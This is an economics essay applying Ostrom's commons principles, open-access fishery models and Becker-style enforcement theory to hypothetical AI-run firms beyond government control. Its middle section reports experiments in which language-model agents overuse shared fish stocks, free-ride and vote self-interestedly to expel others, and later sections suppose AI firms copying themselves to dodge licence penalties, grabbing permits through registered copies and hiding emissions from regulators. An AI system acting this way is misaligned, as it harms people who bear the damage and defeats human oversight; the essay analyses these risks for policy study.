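In Barrett's models of treaties, a pact that nobody enforces stays small or achieves little. Yet some villages have shared pastures and irrigation canals for centuries under rules they made and enforced themselves. Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career working out how they did it. If AI-run firms ever grew too strong for any government to control, they might be able to restrain one another in the same way.

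### Törbel and other long-lived commons

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Families there own their gardens, grain fields and hay meadows but share the high summer pasture. The village's written agreements about land go back to 1224. In 1483 residents founded an association to regulate the pasture, forest and wasteland, and barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using them.

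A rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows up to the pasture than they can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes mostly from a family's own meadows, so a farmer can't buy extra animals just for the summer grass. The villagers count the cows as they go up, which makes the rule easy to check. A local official fines anyone who breaks it and keeps half the money. The count also determines how much cheese each family receives and how much work it owes on the paths and pastures. All the citizens vote on the rules. The pasture is still productive after five centuries, contrary to Hardin's prediction that herdsmen would ruin a shared pasture.

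Other communities take turns using a shared resource. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers draw water from shared canals in turn, and a court of elected irrigators has met every Thursday for centuries to settle their disputes. In the Turkish port of Alanya, fishers used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they began to draw lots each September for a starting place and then move one place along every day. Everyone gets a turn at the good spots, and the fishers whose turn it is are likely to notice anyone who takes their place.

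Commons often fared worse when governments took them over. Ostrom reports in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) that many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s but lacked the staff and money to guard them, so in practice anyone could use them. She also cites a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in which farmers who ran their own crude systems of mud, rock and sticks got better harvests than farmers who depended on concrete and iron systems run by national agencies.

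### The eight principles

The successful communities' rules varied, but Ostrom identified eight general features, which she called design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked them against 91 later studies, including 77 detailed cases, and split three of the principles into two each. The table shows how many successful and failed cases met each principle, leaving out cases with too little information.

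| Principle | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
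| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

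It matters a great deal whom the monitors answer to. Two forests in Nepal had paid guards. In Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid the guards and supervised them. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much from the forest by the end of the study.

On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the 91 studies averaged 3.73. The evidence was weakest for the eighth principle, where the difference between successes and failures could more easily be due to chance. Most of the evidence is correlational and can mislead. One study of 95 Indian forests found that guarded forests were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Similarly, a community whose fishery is thriving may find it easier to keep its meetings and courts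 going.

The nine purely theoretical studies were more critical, averaging 2.33. A common complaint was that fixed boundaries do not suit people such as Sahel herders, who negotiate access to overlapping pastures as they move.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested the effects of agreements and punishment separately. In such experiments, eight people receive tokens each round and can either invest them at a fixed return or put them into a shared resource, where the return per token falls as the group invests more. The other players bear most of that loss, so people tend to invest too much.

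*Collective Action with Incomplete Commitment*, by Schmitt, Swope and Walker, reports that groups with 10 tokens per person earned 34% of the highest profit the resource could yield when they could not talk, and 99% when they could talk before every round, though nobody enforced the promises they made. With 25 tokens each, which allows more overuse, groups earned 21% without talking and 73% with it, again without enforcement.

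Groups with 25 tokens that could pay to fine one another but could not talk used the fines so often that, after subtracting the cost, they kept only about 9% of the possible profit. Groups that talked once and then chose their own system of fines kept about 90%, although groups willing to adopt such a system may have been more cooperative to begin with. In a later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, talking was much more effective than punishment, which did not raise cooperation or yields even when people could also talk.

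Schmitt and colleagues also ran a version in which only six of the eight users could talk to one another. The six struggled to agree on a limit, because the two outsiders might take whatever the six left. They also broke their agreements more often when they could blame the outsiders for the overuse. If only some AI-run firms joined an agreement, they would have the same excuse for breaking it.

### From villages to the planet

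Ostrom regarded every new rule as an experiment that might fail. When many villages try different rules, each can copy what works in the others. But she thought larger organisations also had to settle conflicts between communities, gather scientific knowledge and regulate more global resources. She called this overlapping arrangement "polycentric", meaning it has many centres of authority.

In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues listed the difficulties of scaling up commons governance to global resources. A global resource has far more users, who have less in common. Different resources also affect one another, as when clearing a forest changes the climate. Countries are bound only by treaties they accept, so the most reluctant ones can weaken an agreement. Change is faster, which leaves less time to learn from mistakes, and there is only one Earth to experiment on. Alanya's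 fishers needed more than ten years of trial and error to perfect their system, and an industry that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in that time.

In 2011 Paul Stern, of the US National Research Council, revised Ostrom's principles for global commons and for the risks of new technologies. He pointed out that people often damage a global resource as a side effect of something else, and that much of the harm falls on people in other places or later generations. He recommended investing in science, linking institutions from the local level to the global, and planning for the rules to change. He also wanted everyone with a stake in the resource to help make the rules, and independent monitors to be accountable to them.

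This last change matters most for Case B, where people suffer all the harm but are not among the polluters. Stern's version would give those people a say, but it would not give the firms a reason to accept an arrangement that cost them money.

### The principles among AI-run firms

If AI-run firms set up an association like Törbel's to govern the atmosphere, most of Ostrom's principles could work well among the firms and still do little for people.

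Membership could be clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) recommends standard IDs for AI agents and registries of models, and firms could use something similar to record who had joined, though this would not by itself keep new firms out. But membership also determines whose losses count. In Törbel, the association included the people who lived off the pasture. In Case B, the firms would have no reason to admit people, because people's losses would then count as a reason to cut emissions. The second half of the principle would fail even among the firms, because no group can manage its own part of the atmosphere separately.

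The firms could fit their rules to physical conditions more precisely than any village, but they would choose the conditions that suited machines. They might limit heat where it made cooling expensive and ignore it where it killed crops. They could also share benefits in proportion to contributions, which would leave little for people with no labour or money to contribute. Some human commons make an exception for need. Cox and colleagues report that the acequias, irrigation communities in New Mexico, normally share water by landholding, but in a drought they make sure every member has enough to survive. People outside the firms' association would have no such protection.

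The third principle gives those affected by the rules a say in them. In a village, those bound by the rules also live with the results. A rule about emissions would bind only the firms, so a vote among all of them would satisfy the principle as Ostrom worded it, even though people without a vote would breathe the resulting air. Those people would be like the users Ostrom described, who cannot change their rules and can only do the best they can within them.

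Monitoring should be easier for AI-run firms than for villagers, since the firms could exchange meter readings every second. The monitors would also be accountable to the users of the resource, as Ostrom's fourth principle requires, but those users would be firms, which would want to detect threats to their equipment and might not measure whether the water was fit to drink.

Graduated penalties, Ostrom's fifth principle, suit a resource that recovers. If a farmer sends one cow too many, a small fine is enough, because the grass will grow back. Leniency is dangerous near a threshold. Suppose the hundred firms agree to emit 50 units each, or 5,000 in total, and give only a warning for a first offence. If 21 of them emit 100 units in the same year, the total reaches 6,050, above the earlier threshold of 6,000. Firms running on the same AI model might well break the rule at the same time. Graduated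 penalties would therefore fail to protect even the firms, if they too stood to lose from the catastrophe.

Firms could probably settle disputes with one another in seconds, so the sixth principle would hold among them. But a farmer whose well had run dry would have no case, because no firm would have broken the association's rules.

The seventh principle protects users from governments that overrule them. Firms that had outgrown the state would not need this protection, but people would need it against the firms. A town could go on managing its own forest or river only if the firms did not interfere.

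Finally, the firms could form layers of organisation, with local bodies for water and a global one for waste heat. Cities and countries could have a place too, but only while they had enough leverage to keep it.

In Ostrom's cases, the people who made the rules depended on the resource. A farmer who ruined Törbel's pasture would have had nowhere to send his own cows. When she studied a community, Ostrom asked how much its members relied on the resource and how far ahead they were likely to look. Successful groups tended to admit permanent local residents with a long-term stake. *Governance by Design* (2026), which applies her principles to societies of AI agents, adds that Ostrom could assume stable shared values within a local community, whereas designers of agent societies would have to create such values and keep checking them.

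Even a perfectly run association could do no more than the joint pacts described earlier. It would change nothing in Case B, and in Case A it would still leave total emissions at 8,000, above the threshold of 6,000, unless the catastrophe hurt the firms enough to make them cut further.

### What AI systems might do better than villagers

If the firms did need a habitable planet, they might govern it better than people have. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. Designers may also be able to make agents that don't shirk, which would reduce the need for supervision. The agents might also be able to read one another's source code before deciding what to do.

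This last ability could make promises much more reliable. Suppose every firm in Case A publishes a program that sets its emissions at 80 units if all the other firms are running the same program, and at 99.8 otherwise. A firm can gain by cheating on an ordinary pact, but here a firm that switched to a program with higher emissions would cause all the others to emit 99.8, and it would earn 3,004 instead of 3,200. Barrett doubted that parties to a treaty would carry out a punishment that also hurt them, but these firms would have no chance to reconsider.

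The firms would need proof that the published program was the one controlling the factory, and that nobody could replace it at the last moment. Reading the code might not be enough because, as Hadfield and Koh explain, today's language models consist of hundreds of billions of numbers, and how they work is still largely a mystery. Two programs could check that they were identical without anyone understanding how they work, but a hundred competing firms would probably not all use identical systems.

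Better cooperation among firms can also harm everyone else. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in experiments and in real markets. If AI-run firms could make binding promises to one another, they might use them to demand more money from people who wanted to pay for cleaner air.

### Language models that share a lake

Researchers have begun to test AI agents on commons problems, mostly with language models. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. The fish last indefinitely if each agent takes 10 tons a month, but run out in the first month if each takes 20.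 Other versions use a pasture or a river.

The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Most of the others used up the resource within a month or two. This was a bad result even for a selfish agent, which ended up with about 20 tons when it could have had 120.

Communication helped the models, as it helps people. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four best models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. Telling agents in their instructions that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount extended its life by four months on average. In another test, a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, although in at least one run the others persuaded the newcomer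 to catch less.

These models are now old, and Piatti and colleagues attribute many of the failures to a poor grasp of long-term consequences, which newer models may understand better. But better reasoning may also lead an agent to leave conservation to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to free-ride in public goods games.

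In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm let agents make binding laws for a similar fishery. The agents wrote each law as a short computer program that could limit catches, fine a member, move resources between accounts or expel someone. Software previewed the law's effects, and the agents then voted. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, and ran each one five times in every condition. The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Groups that expelled members could still count as successes.

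| State of the fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough fish for five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole run | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too few for five agents in later rounds | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Even the improvement in the first row could be due to chance once the analysis allows for the number of comparisons. When there were too few fish, letting the models reason for longer raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups succeeded by reducing their membership. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the success rate by the same amount, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, the success rate was 15%.

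The agents often proposed laws to expel someone but rarely passed them. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of these passed. Agents also voted in their own interest. Qwen 3.5 122B supported expulsion laws it had proposed 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% when it named Qwen's own agent. Small changes in presentation also affected votes. In a controlled test, agents approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis.

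*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies agents' overuse of shared energy, a resource that AI systems would need. It treats this overuse as a self-defeating failure of coordination and compares it with what a planner who controlled everyone's use could achieve. Such failures would be dangerous even for firms that shared all the harm from their activities.

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents can each behave well and still do harm as a group. They want researchers to test models together with the rules they operate under. They concentrate on sanctions, which they think should be easy to understand, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, much like the small first fines in Ostrom's villages. They also think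 people should have a say in the values built into AI institutions for as long as people bear the consequences.

None of these fishing experiments tests whether AI agents would protect people. The agents need the fish themselves, so the experiments resemble Törbel much more than Case B. Even in GovSim's river version, where the agents own factories that pollute the water, the factories cannot keep producing once the clean water runs out, and nobody lives downstream. A more relevant experiment would add a village that drinks from the river but has no factory and no vote. Rehm's agents approved harm much more readily when they could not see who would suffer it, which gives some reason to expect that the village would do badly.

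## Rapid entry of new users

Törbel's association barred newcomers from its pasture, in line with Ostrom's principle that it should be clear who may use a resource. Many resources have no such rule until people have already damaged them. Until then, anyone with a boat or a rifle can start fishing or hunting, and more people do as long as it is profitable. AI-run firms might multiply faster, because a firm made up of software and machines could build copies of itself.

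### A fishery that anyone can join

Economists usually analyse open access with the Gordon–Schaefer model, named after the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer. Each year, a stock of S fish grows by

rS(1 − S/K)

where K is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Each boat catches a share a of the stock, so E boats catch aES. If fish sell at a price p and a boat costs c a year to run, each boat makes a profit of paS − c. New boats arrive as long as this is positive, so entry stops when the stock has fallen to

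S = c/(pa)

Suppose the sea can support 100,000 tonnes of fish, the stock's yearly growth rate r is 0.5, each boat catches 1% of the stock a year, and running a boat for a year costs as much as 400 tonnes of fish sell for. Boats break even when the stock is 40,000 tonnes. At that point 30 boats catch 12,000 tonnes a year, which is the amount that grows back, and nobody makes a profit. With only 15 boats, the stock would settle at 70,000 tonnes and the yearly catch would be 10,500 tonnes, of which 4,500 would be profit.

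Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people call overexploitation in fisheries comes from this loss of profit, or "rent". According to Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, whether the fish also die out depends on the smallest population that can sustain itself and the smallest that is worth exploiting. If better equipment let each boat catch 4% of the stock, boats would break even at 10,000 tonnes. A species that needed 20,000 tonnes to survive would then die out while fishing was still profitable.

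The same comparison applies to a resource that people share with AI-run firms. Firms might keep pumping an aquifer profitably long after the water is too salty to drink. Boats in a fishery earn less as fish become scarce, which weakly discourages further fishing. Pollution in Case B of the hundred-firm example has no such check, because all the harm falls on people and the firms earn just as much as the air gets worse.

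### When a sole owner uses up the resource

Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that even a single owner of a whole fishery, who can keep other boats out, may make more money by using up the stock than by preserving it. Suppose a company owns whales worth $1 million that multiply by at most 5% a year, and other investments return 10%. Leaving the whales alone earns at most $50,000 a year, while killing them all and investing the money earns $100,000 a year. Clark concluded that it could be profitable to hunt blue whales until too few were left to be worth finding.

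If catching the animals costs almost nothing, the most profitable stock to keep is

(K/2)(1 − δ/r)

where δ is the return on other investments. In the fishery above, an owner who could earn 5% elsewhere would keep 45,000 tonnes. An owner who could earn 50% or more would keep none.

Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) later found in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that when selling a lot at once reduces the gain from each unit, a high return on other investments makes extinction profitable only if the stock is already small. But Cropper showed in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that if a species needs a minimum population to survive, an owner who starts with few enough animals does best to kill them all, whatever the return on other investments.

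Fast industrial growth would make Clark's result much more important. An industry that doubles every year offers an annual return of 100%, and few living things multiply that quickly. When they are scarce, North Sea herring populations can grow by about 80% a year and bison populations by about 20%. An AI-run firm that owned either population and could invest the proceeds in new factories would have a reason to sell it off. Private property, one of Hardin's two remedies for the commons, would then protect the resource only if the owner valued it for something other than the return.

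### Why fast entry overshoots

In the simple model, entry stops when profit reaches zero. In practice, owners build boats based on last year's profits, and the fish need time to breed. Suppose the fleet in the example starts with five boats and doubles after each profitable year.

| Year | Boats | Stock at start (thousand tonnes) | Catch | Regrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 95 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
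| 3 | 20 | 87.9 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 75.6 | 30.3 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 54.6 | 43.7 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 160 | 23.3 | Everything | – |

Every boat makes a profit through year 5, so 160 boats go out in year 6, enough to catch all the fish that are left. With the same prices, costs and fish, a fleet that grew or shrank by 3% a year would take about 65 years to reach a peak of 34 boats. The stock would dip to about 37,000 tonnes and then recover towards 40,000.

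Bjørndal and Conrad (1987), in *The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery*, found a milder version of this effect. In one of their simulations, fleet and stock settled at steady levels. When they made entry 75% faster and changed nothing else, both rose and fell in an endless cycle.

Bjørndal and Conrad studied North Sea herring, which Norwegian boats began to catch in 1963 with purse seines, large nets that close around a whole school. Herring stay in schools even when there are few of them, and boats can find the schools with electronic equipment. They estimated that halving the stock reduced each boat's catch by only about a third. Profits therefore fell too slowly to drive enough boats away. Many Norwegian boats left after 1968, but the remaining boats still caught herring faster than the stock could replace them.

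Norway and the European Economic Community closed the herring fishery at the end of 1977, and by 1983 the stock had recovered to an estimated 600,000 tonnes. Bjørndal and Conrad calculate that the herring could have died out by 1983 if the fishery had stayed open and scarcity had raised the price from 735 kroner a tonne in 1975 to 2,000.

### Bison, fur seals and sea urchins

*Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2011) estimates that 10 to 15 million American bison were left around 1865, mostly on the Great Plains. Their hides were almost worthless except in winter, when the thick coats made good robes. In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn the hides into leather for boot soles and machine belts, and hunters rushed to the plains.

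Taylor calculates that hunters could sustainably have killed at most 750,000 bison a year on the plains. By one contemporary estimate, they were killing fewer than 500,000 a year before 1870. The export trade then added almost nine million between 1871 and 1883, an average of nearly 700,000 a year. The peak was much higher, and in 1875 Britain and France together imported more than a million hides, according to Macmillan's *Buffalo Hide Imports*. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained on the plains.

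The glut of bison hides hardly lowered their price, because bison leather competed with cattle leather on a large world market. Hunters therefore didn't face the drop in price that would normally have discouraged them. Many Americans objected to the slaughter, and The Times of London predicted in August 1872 that it would wipe out the herds within a few years. Little new regulation followed. Taylor contrasts the law's slow response with the market's immediate one.

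Fur seals in the North Pacific declined more slowly. According to *What Is Missing?*, hunting them at sea began around 1868, peaked in 1892 and had almost ended by 1910. A fleet of about 300 boats killed up to 75,000 a year, most of them pregnant females. The economist James Wilen analysed the hunt in a 1976 paper, later reprinted as *Common Property Resources and the Dynamics of Overexploitation* (2018). In his results, the stock began to rise again after its first fall, as the open-access model predicts once enough hunters leave. Bjørndal and Conrad contrast this with the herring. In 1911 the countries involved agreed to ban hunting at sea, and the herd then grew by about 8% a year.

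The sea urchin trade shows how demand from one market can deplete stocks on many coasts in turn. After Japan's own stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, its buyers looked further and further away, from Korea and the American west coast to Chile, Russia and the north-west Atlantic. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) warns that such exploitation can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. The term "roving bandits" comes from Mancur Olson and describes users with no tie to a place and so no reason to conserve what is there (University of Maine, *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries*).

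The buyers often moved, while local people did the harvesting. In California, almost anyone with a boat, an air compressor and a diving suit could take part, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The state's recorded catch rose from 200 pounds in 1971 to 26.3 million in 1981.

The buyers reached Maine in 1987. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues report in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* that the catch rose from 1.4 million pounds that year to about 42 million in 1993. It doubled roughly every 15 months, close to the doubling time Binder estimates for automated industry. Maine first required a special permit in 1992 and stopped issuing new licences in 1994, the year after the peak, when nearly 3,000 people were already harvesting. By 2009 the catch had fallen to 1.45 million pounds.

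Closing the fishery completely might not bring the urchins back. They had kept the seabed clear by grazing on kelp. Once they were gone, the kelp grew back and sheltered crabs that eat young urchins. The Press Herald (2013) reports that the stock may not recover unless fish that eat the crabs become more common. The harvest had pushed the ecosystem past an unknown threshold.

### When regulation keeps pace

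British Columbia's green sea urchin fishery began in 1987, as did Maine's fishery for the same species. *Management of the British Columbia Sea Urchin Fisheries* (Muse, 1998) reports that the authorities limited entry in 1991 and made individual quotas official in 1995. The fishery survived, with 49 licences in a later count. Maine relied mainly on seasons and size limits and never set a total catch. The comparison is only suggestive because the two coasts differ in other ways, but British Columbia acted three years sooner than Maine and also limited what each licence holder could take.

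Quotas alone are not enough to protect a fishery. British Columbia introduced them for both abalone, a type of shellfish, and geoduck, a large burrowing clam. Abalone live in shallow water, where poachers could easily reach them, and that fishery collapsed and closed in 1990. Geoducks live as deep as 300 feet, and divers need high-pressure hoses and air supplied from the surface to collect them. The geoduck fishery prospered, and the industry paid for much of the monitoring.

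Copeland and Taylor (2009), in *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons*, use this pair of cases to illustrate a model of when regulation works. In the model, a government gives each of N people a limited time to fish and takes away the right to fish from anyone it catches cheating. People obey only if the legal fishing they stand to lose is worth enough. The government therefore has to allow each person at least 1/Φ of full-time fishing, where

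Φ = 1 + ρ/d

Here ρ is the rate at which the government catches cheats, and d is the rate at which people discount the future, including their chance of dying. Copeland and Taylor call Φ "enforcement power."

Suppose ρ is 0.45 a year and d is 0.05, so that Φ is 10. If 250 people in the fishery above own boats, the government can limit fishing to the equivalent of 25 full-time boats. That is fewer than the 30 that open access would bring, so some profit and some extra fish remain. If 500 people own boats, the lowest limit they will obey is 50 boats, which is more than would fish without any rules, so doubling the number of users makes the regulation useless. To restore the limit of 25, the government would have to catch cheats about twice as fast.

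Better fishing gear has a similar effect, because each boat takes more. Copeland and Taylor conclude that monitoring has to improve at least as fast as harvesting. They also find that a high price can help regulation, because fishers then lose more if their right to fish is taken away. This partly explains why a boom in demand saved the geoduck fishery but destroyed others.

Future income from a licence would be worth much less to an AI-run firm that could double its capital every year. On this model, that would weaken enforcement, even though such firms do not die of old age, which might otherwise make them easier to govern. With d at 1 instead of 0.05, enforcement power falls from 10 to 1.45, and 250 firms could not be held below the equivalent of 172 full-time boats. A firm that lost its licence might also come back as a copy under another name, in which case the penalty would have almost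 no effect on it.

### Firms that copy themselves

Suppose a resource renews itself by 5 units a year and each firm takes 0.1 units a year. Ten firms take 1 unit. If the number of firms doubles every year, annual use rises to 2 units, then 4, then 8. Use is below the renewal rate at 40 firms and far above it a year later. If the number of firms grew by 3% a year instead, use would take about 23 years to rise from 4 units to 8.

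People have less time to react than those figures suggest, because the limit is 50 firms. From 40 firms, annual doubling reaches it in about four months, while 3% annual growth takes seven and a half years. Maine took five years to require a permit and seven to stop issuing licences. In seven years of annual doubling, ten firms would become 1,280. People would have more than two years if they acted when there were only ten firms, but use would then be a fifth of the safe level and few would see a reason to hurry. Biopolitical's *Marine resources and property rights* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Berkes and colleagues draw the same lesson from fisheries, that institutions to restrain use have to exist before the resource is at risk.

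Copying an AI system takes little time if there are computers to run it on. Building another mine or smelter takes much longer, and Binder estimates that the physical plant would double in one to two years. The number of firms on paper could therefore grow much faster than the harm they do, which matters for any rule that counts firms.

In the hundred-firm example, new firms have very different effects under a tax than under a cap. The table assumes that firms buy their permits from the government.

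| Firms | Total emissions, tax of 60 | Profit per firm, tax of 60 | Permit price, cap of 4,000 | Profit per firm, cap of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,000 | 800 | 60 | 800 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| 400 | 16,000 | 800 | 90 | 50 |

Under the tax, doubling the number of firms doubles total emissions. If each unit did 60 of harm however much was emitted in total, 8,000 units would be efficient for 200 firms. But if emissions above 6,000 units cause a catastrophe, the tax no longer prevents it once the number of firms passes 150, about seven months into the first doubling. Under the cap, 200 firms would emit only 20 units each.

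A cap also slows the copying of firms, because each new firm raises the permit price and leaves less profit for the next. Under the tax, the two-hundredth firm is as profitable as the first. If a firm has to make a profit of 200 a year to be worth building, copying stops at 200 firms under the cap but never stops under the tax.

This works only if newcomers have to buy their permits. If the government divided 4,000 permits equally among all registered firms, and there were about 100 of them, one firm could register 99 copies of itself and collect about half the permits.

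### Limits on entry

If a government licensed firms as it licenses fishing boats, the licence would have to limit what each firm uses or emits, and it would then work much like a permit under a cap. Copeland and Taylor point out that fishers get around limits on equipment by increasing whatever the rules don't limit, such as the size of their boats. Similarly, an AI-run firm that could not set up a copy of itself could build a second factory under its existing licence.

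Energy is a better thing to limit, because every factory needs it. A government that controlled the grid could refuse new connections, though this would not stop firms that generated their own power. An energy limit would hold down waste heat but do less to prevent other harms, such as the loss of farmland.

Limiting the supply of chips is another possibility, since both AI systems and robots need them and few factories can make the most advanced ones. This would slow the growth in the number of firms without anyone having to count them. It would not reduce the harm done by machines that already had their chips, and it would work only until AI-run firms had their own chip factories.

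Limits on entry tend to last when existing users have a reason to defend them. Geoduck harvesters helped pay for monitoring because poachers would have taken their clams. Maine's lobster fishery, which the University of Maine contrasts with the state's urchin fishery, also depends on local harvesters who expect to keep fishing there.

Geoduck harvesters have a reason to defend their quotas, because without them they would soon have no geoducks. AI-run firms with permits would have a weaker reason to defend a cap. Suppose the first hundred firms in Case B received 40 free permits each and a hundred newcomers received none. Each of the original firms would use 20 permits and sell 20 at a price of 80, gaining 3,400 in total. It would therefore oppose giving free permits to newcomers. But it would gain 5,000 if there were no cap, because the damage does not hurt it.

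## Enforcement behind taxes, permits and contracts

A firm that earns more by ignoring a cap will comply only if someone can make cheating cost more than obeying. Economists have often taken this enforcement for granted. In a survey of research on environmental enforcement, Cohen quotes a 1992 review by Cropper and Oates, who found that most of the economics of environmental regulation "assumes that polluters comply with existing directives."

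Each remedy asks a firm to do something it would rather not do, and relies on someone who can insist.

| Remedy | What the firm would rather not do | What compels it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Report its emissions and pay for them | Audits, penalties and the power to seize property |
| Permits | Stop emitting when its permits run out | Monitors, with fines or deposits |
| Contract to pollute less | Keep its promise once it has the money | A court that can award damages |
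| People's right to refuse pollution | Ask first | Police who can close the plant |
| Climate club | Limit its emissions | Customs officers who can tax or stop its goods |
| Users' association | Pay a fine to its neighbours | The neighbours' power to shut it out |

Some agreements need no enforcer because every member gains by keeping them, as when firms agree to stay below a known threshold and crossing it would ruin them all. In Case B of the hundred-firm example, all the harm falls on people, so the firms have no such agreement to keep.

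### The tax or the expected penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law like any other economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money on something else. The two main deterrents are the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder, and he regarded crime as one kind of activity that harms outsiders.

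His model implies that a firm facing a pollution tax pays either the tax or the expected penalty for evading it, whichever is smaller. Suppose the government taxes the Case B firms 60 a unit and charges them 100, including the unpaid tax, for every hidden unit it finds. If it finds half of them, hiding a unit costs a firm 50 on average. That is less than the tax, so the firm hides everything and emits 50 units, the point at which its marginal benefit falls to 50. If the government finds only a tenth, the firm emits 90 units. The tax works as intended only if the government finds at least 60% of hidden units. If it finds less than 40%, total emissions pass the earlier threshold of 6,000.

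A cap has the same weakness. No firm will pay more for a permit than it expects to lose by emitting without one, so an expected penalty of 60 keeps the permit price at or below 60. A price of 60 is just high enough to hold 100 firms to a cap of 4,000 units. Holding 200 firms to the same cap would require a price of 80. With the expected penalty still at 60, each firm would emit 40 units, half of them without permits, for a total of 8,000. A cap can therefore limit a growing industry's emissions only if the expected penalty rises too.

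The government can raise the expected penalty by finding more cheats or by fining them more. Finding them takes police, inspectors and courts, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. In the example, the government could find 1% of hidden units and charge 6,000 for each. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely when they caught so few. The policy works less well on offenders who enjoy risk, because they respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker cites evidence that serious criminals in the United States were like this.

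### Firms that cannot pay

Very large fines are also limited because a firm cannot lose more than it owns, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose a Case B firm has assets of 20,000, the fine is 6,000 a unit and the detection rate is 1%. If the government discovers all the hidden units at once, the fine for four units already exceeds the firm's assets, so hiding more adds nothing to its possible loss. The firm would therefore emit 100 units, gaining 5,000 and risking an average loss of 200, while an honest firm would keep 800 after tax.

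Economists who study punishment make a similar point about kidnapping. If kidnappers already face the heaviest sentence, they risk no extra punishment by killing the victim.

The problem is worst for rare disasters. Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $1,000,000 of harm, and a safety system costing $5,000 a year would prevent it. The system is worth buying, since it prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year. But a firm that owns only $100,000 can't lose more than that, so it expects to lose just $1,000 a year without the system and does not buy it. A large firm can limit its losses in the same way by moving its dangerous work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

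Governments can require such firms to buy insurance or pay a deposit. An insurer that had to cover the full million would want the safety system installed. But no insurer could cover the loss of a habitable planet, and a deposit that large would amount to a ban. Penalties would therefore have to apply to each unit of emissions well before the threshold is reached, while the firm could still pay and people could still collect.

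### Why firms comply when penalties are weak

On Becker's reasoning, we would expect polluters to cheat far more than they do. *Regulatory Dealing* describes this puzzle, often called the Harrington paradox after the economist Winston Harrington. Firms comply much of the time, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violators it finds and the expected penalties for those it does pursue are small compared with the cost of complying.

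In 1988 Harrington proposed that regulators could get more compliance from weak penalties by treating firms according to their record. In his model, a firm that fails an inspection moves to a watch list, where it faces stricter treatment until it passes a later inspection.

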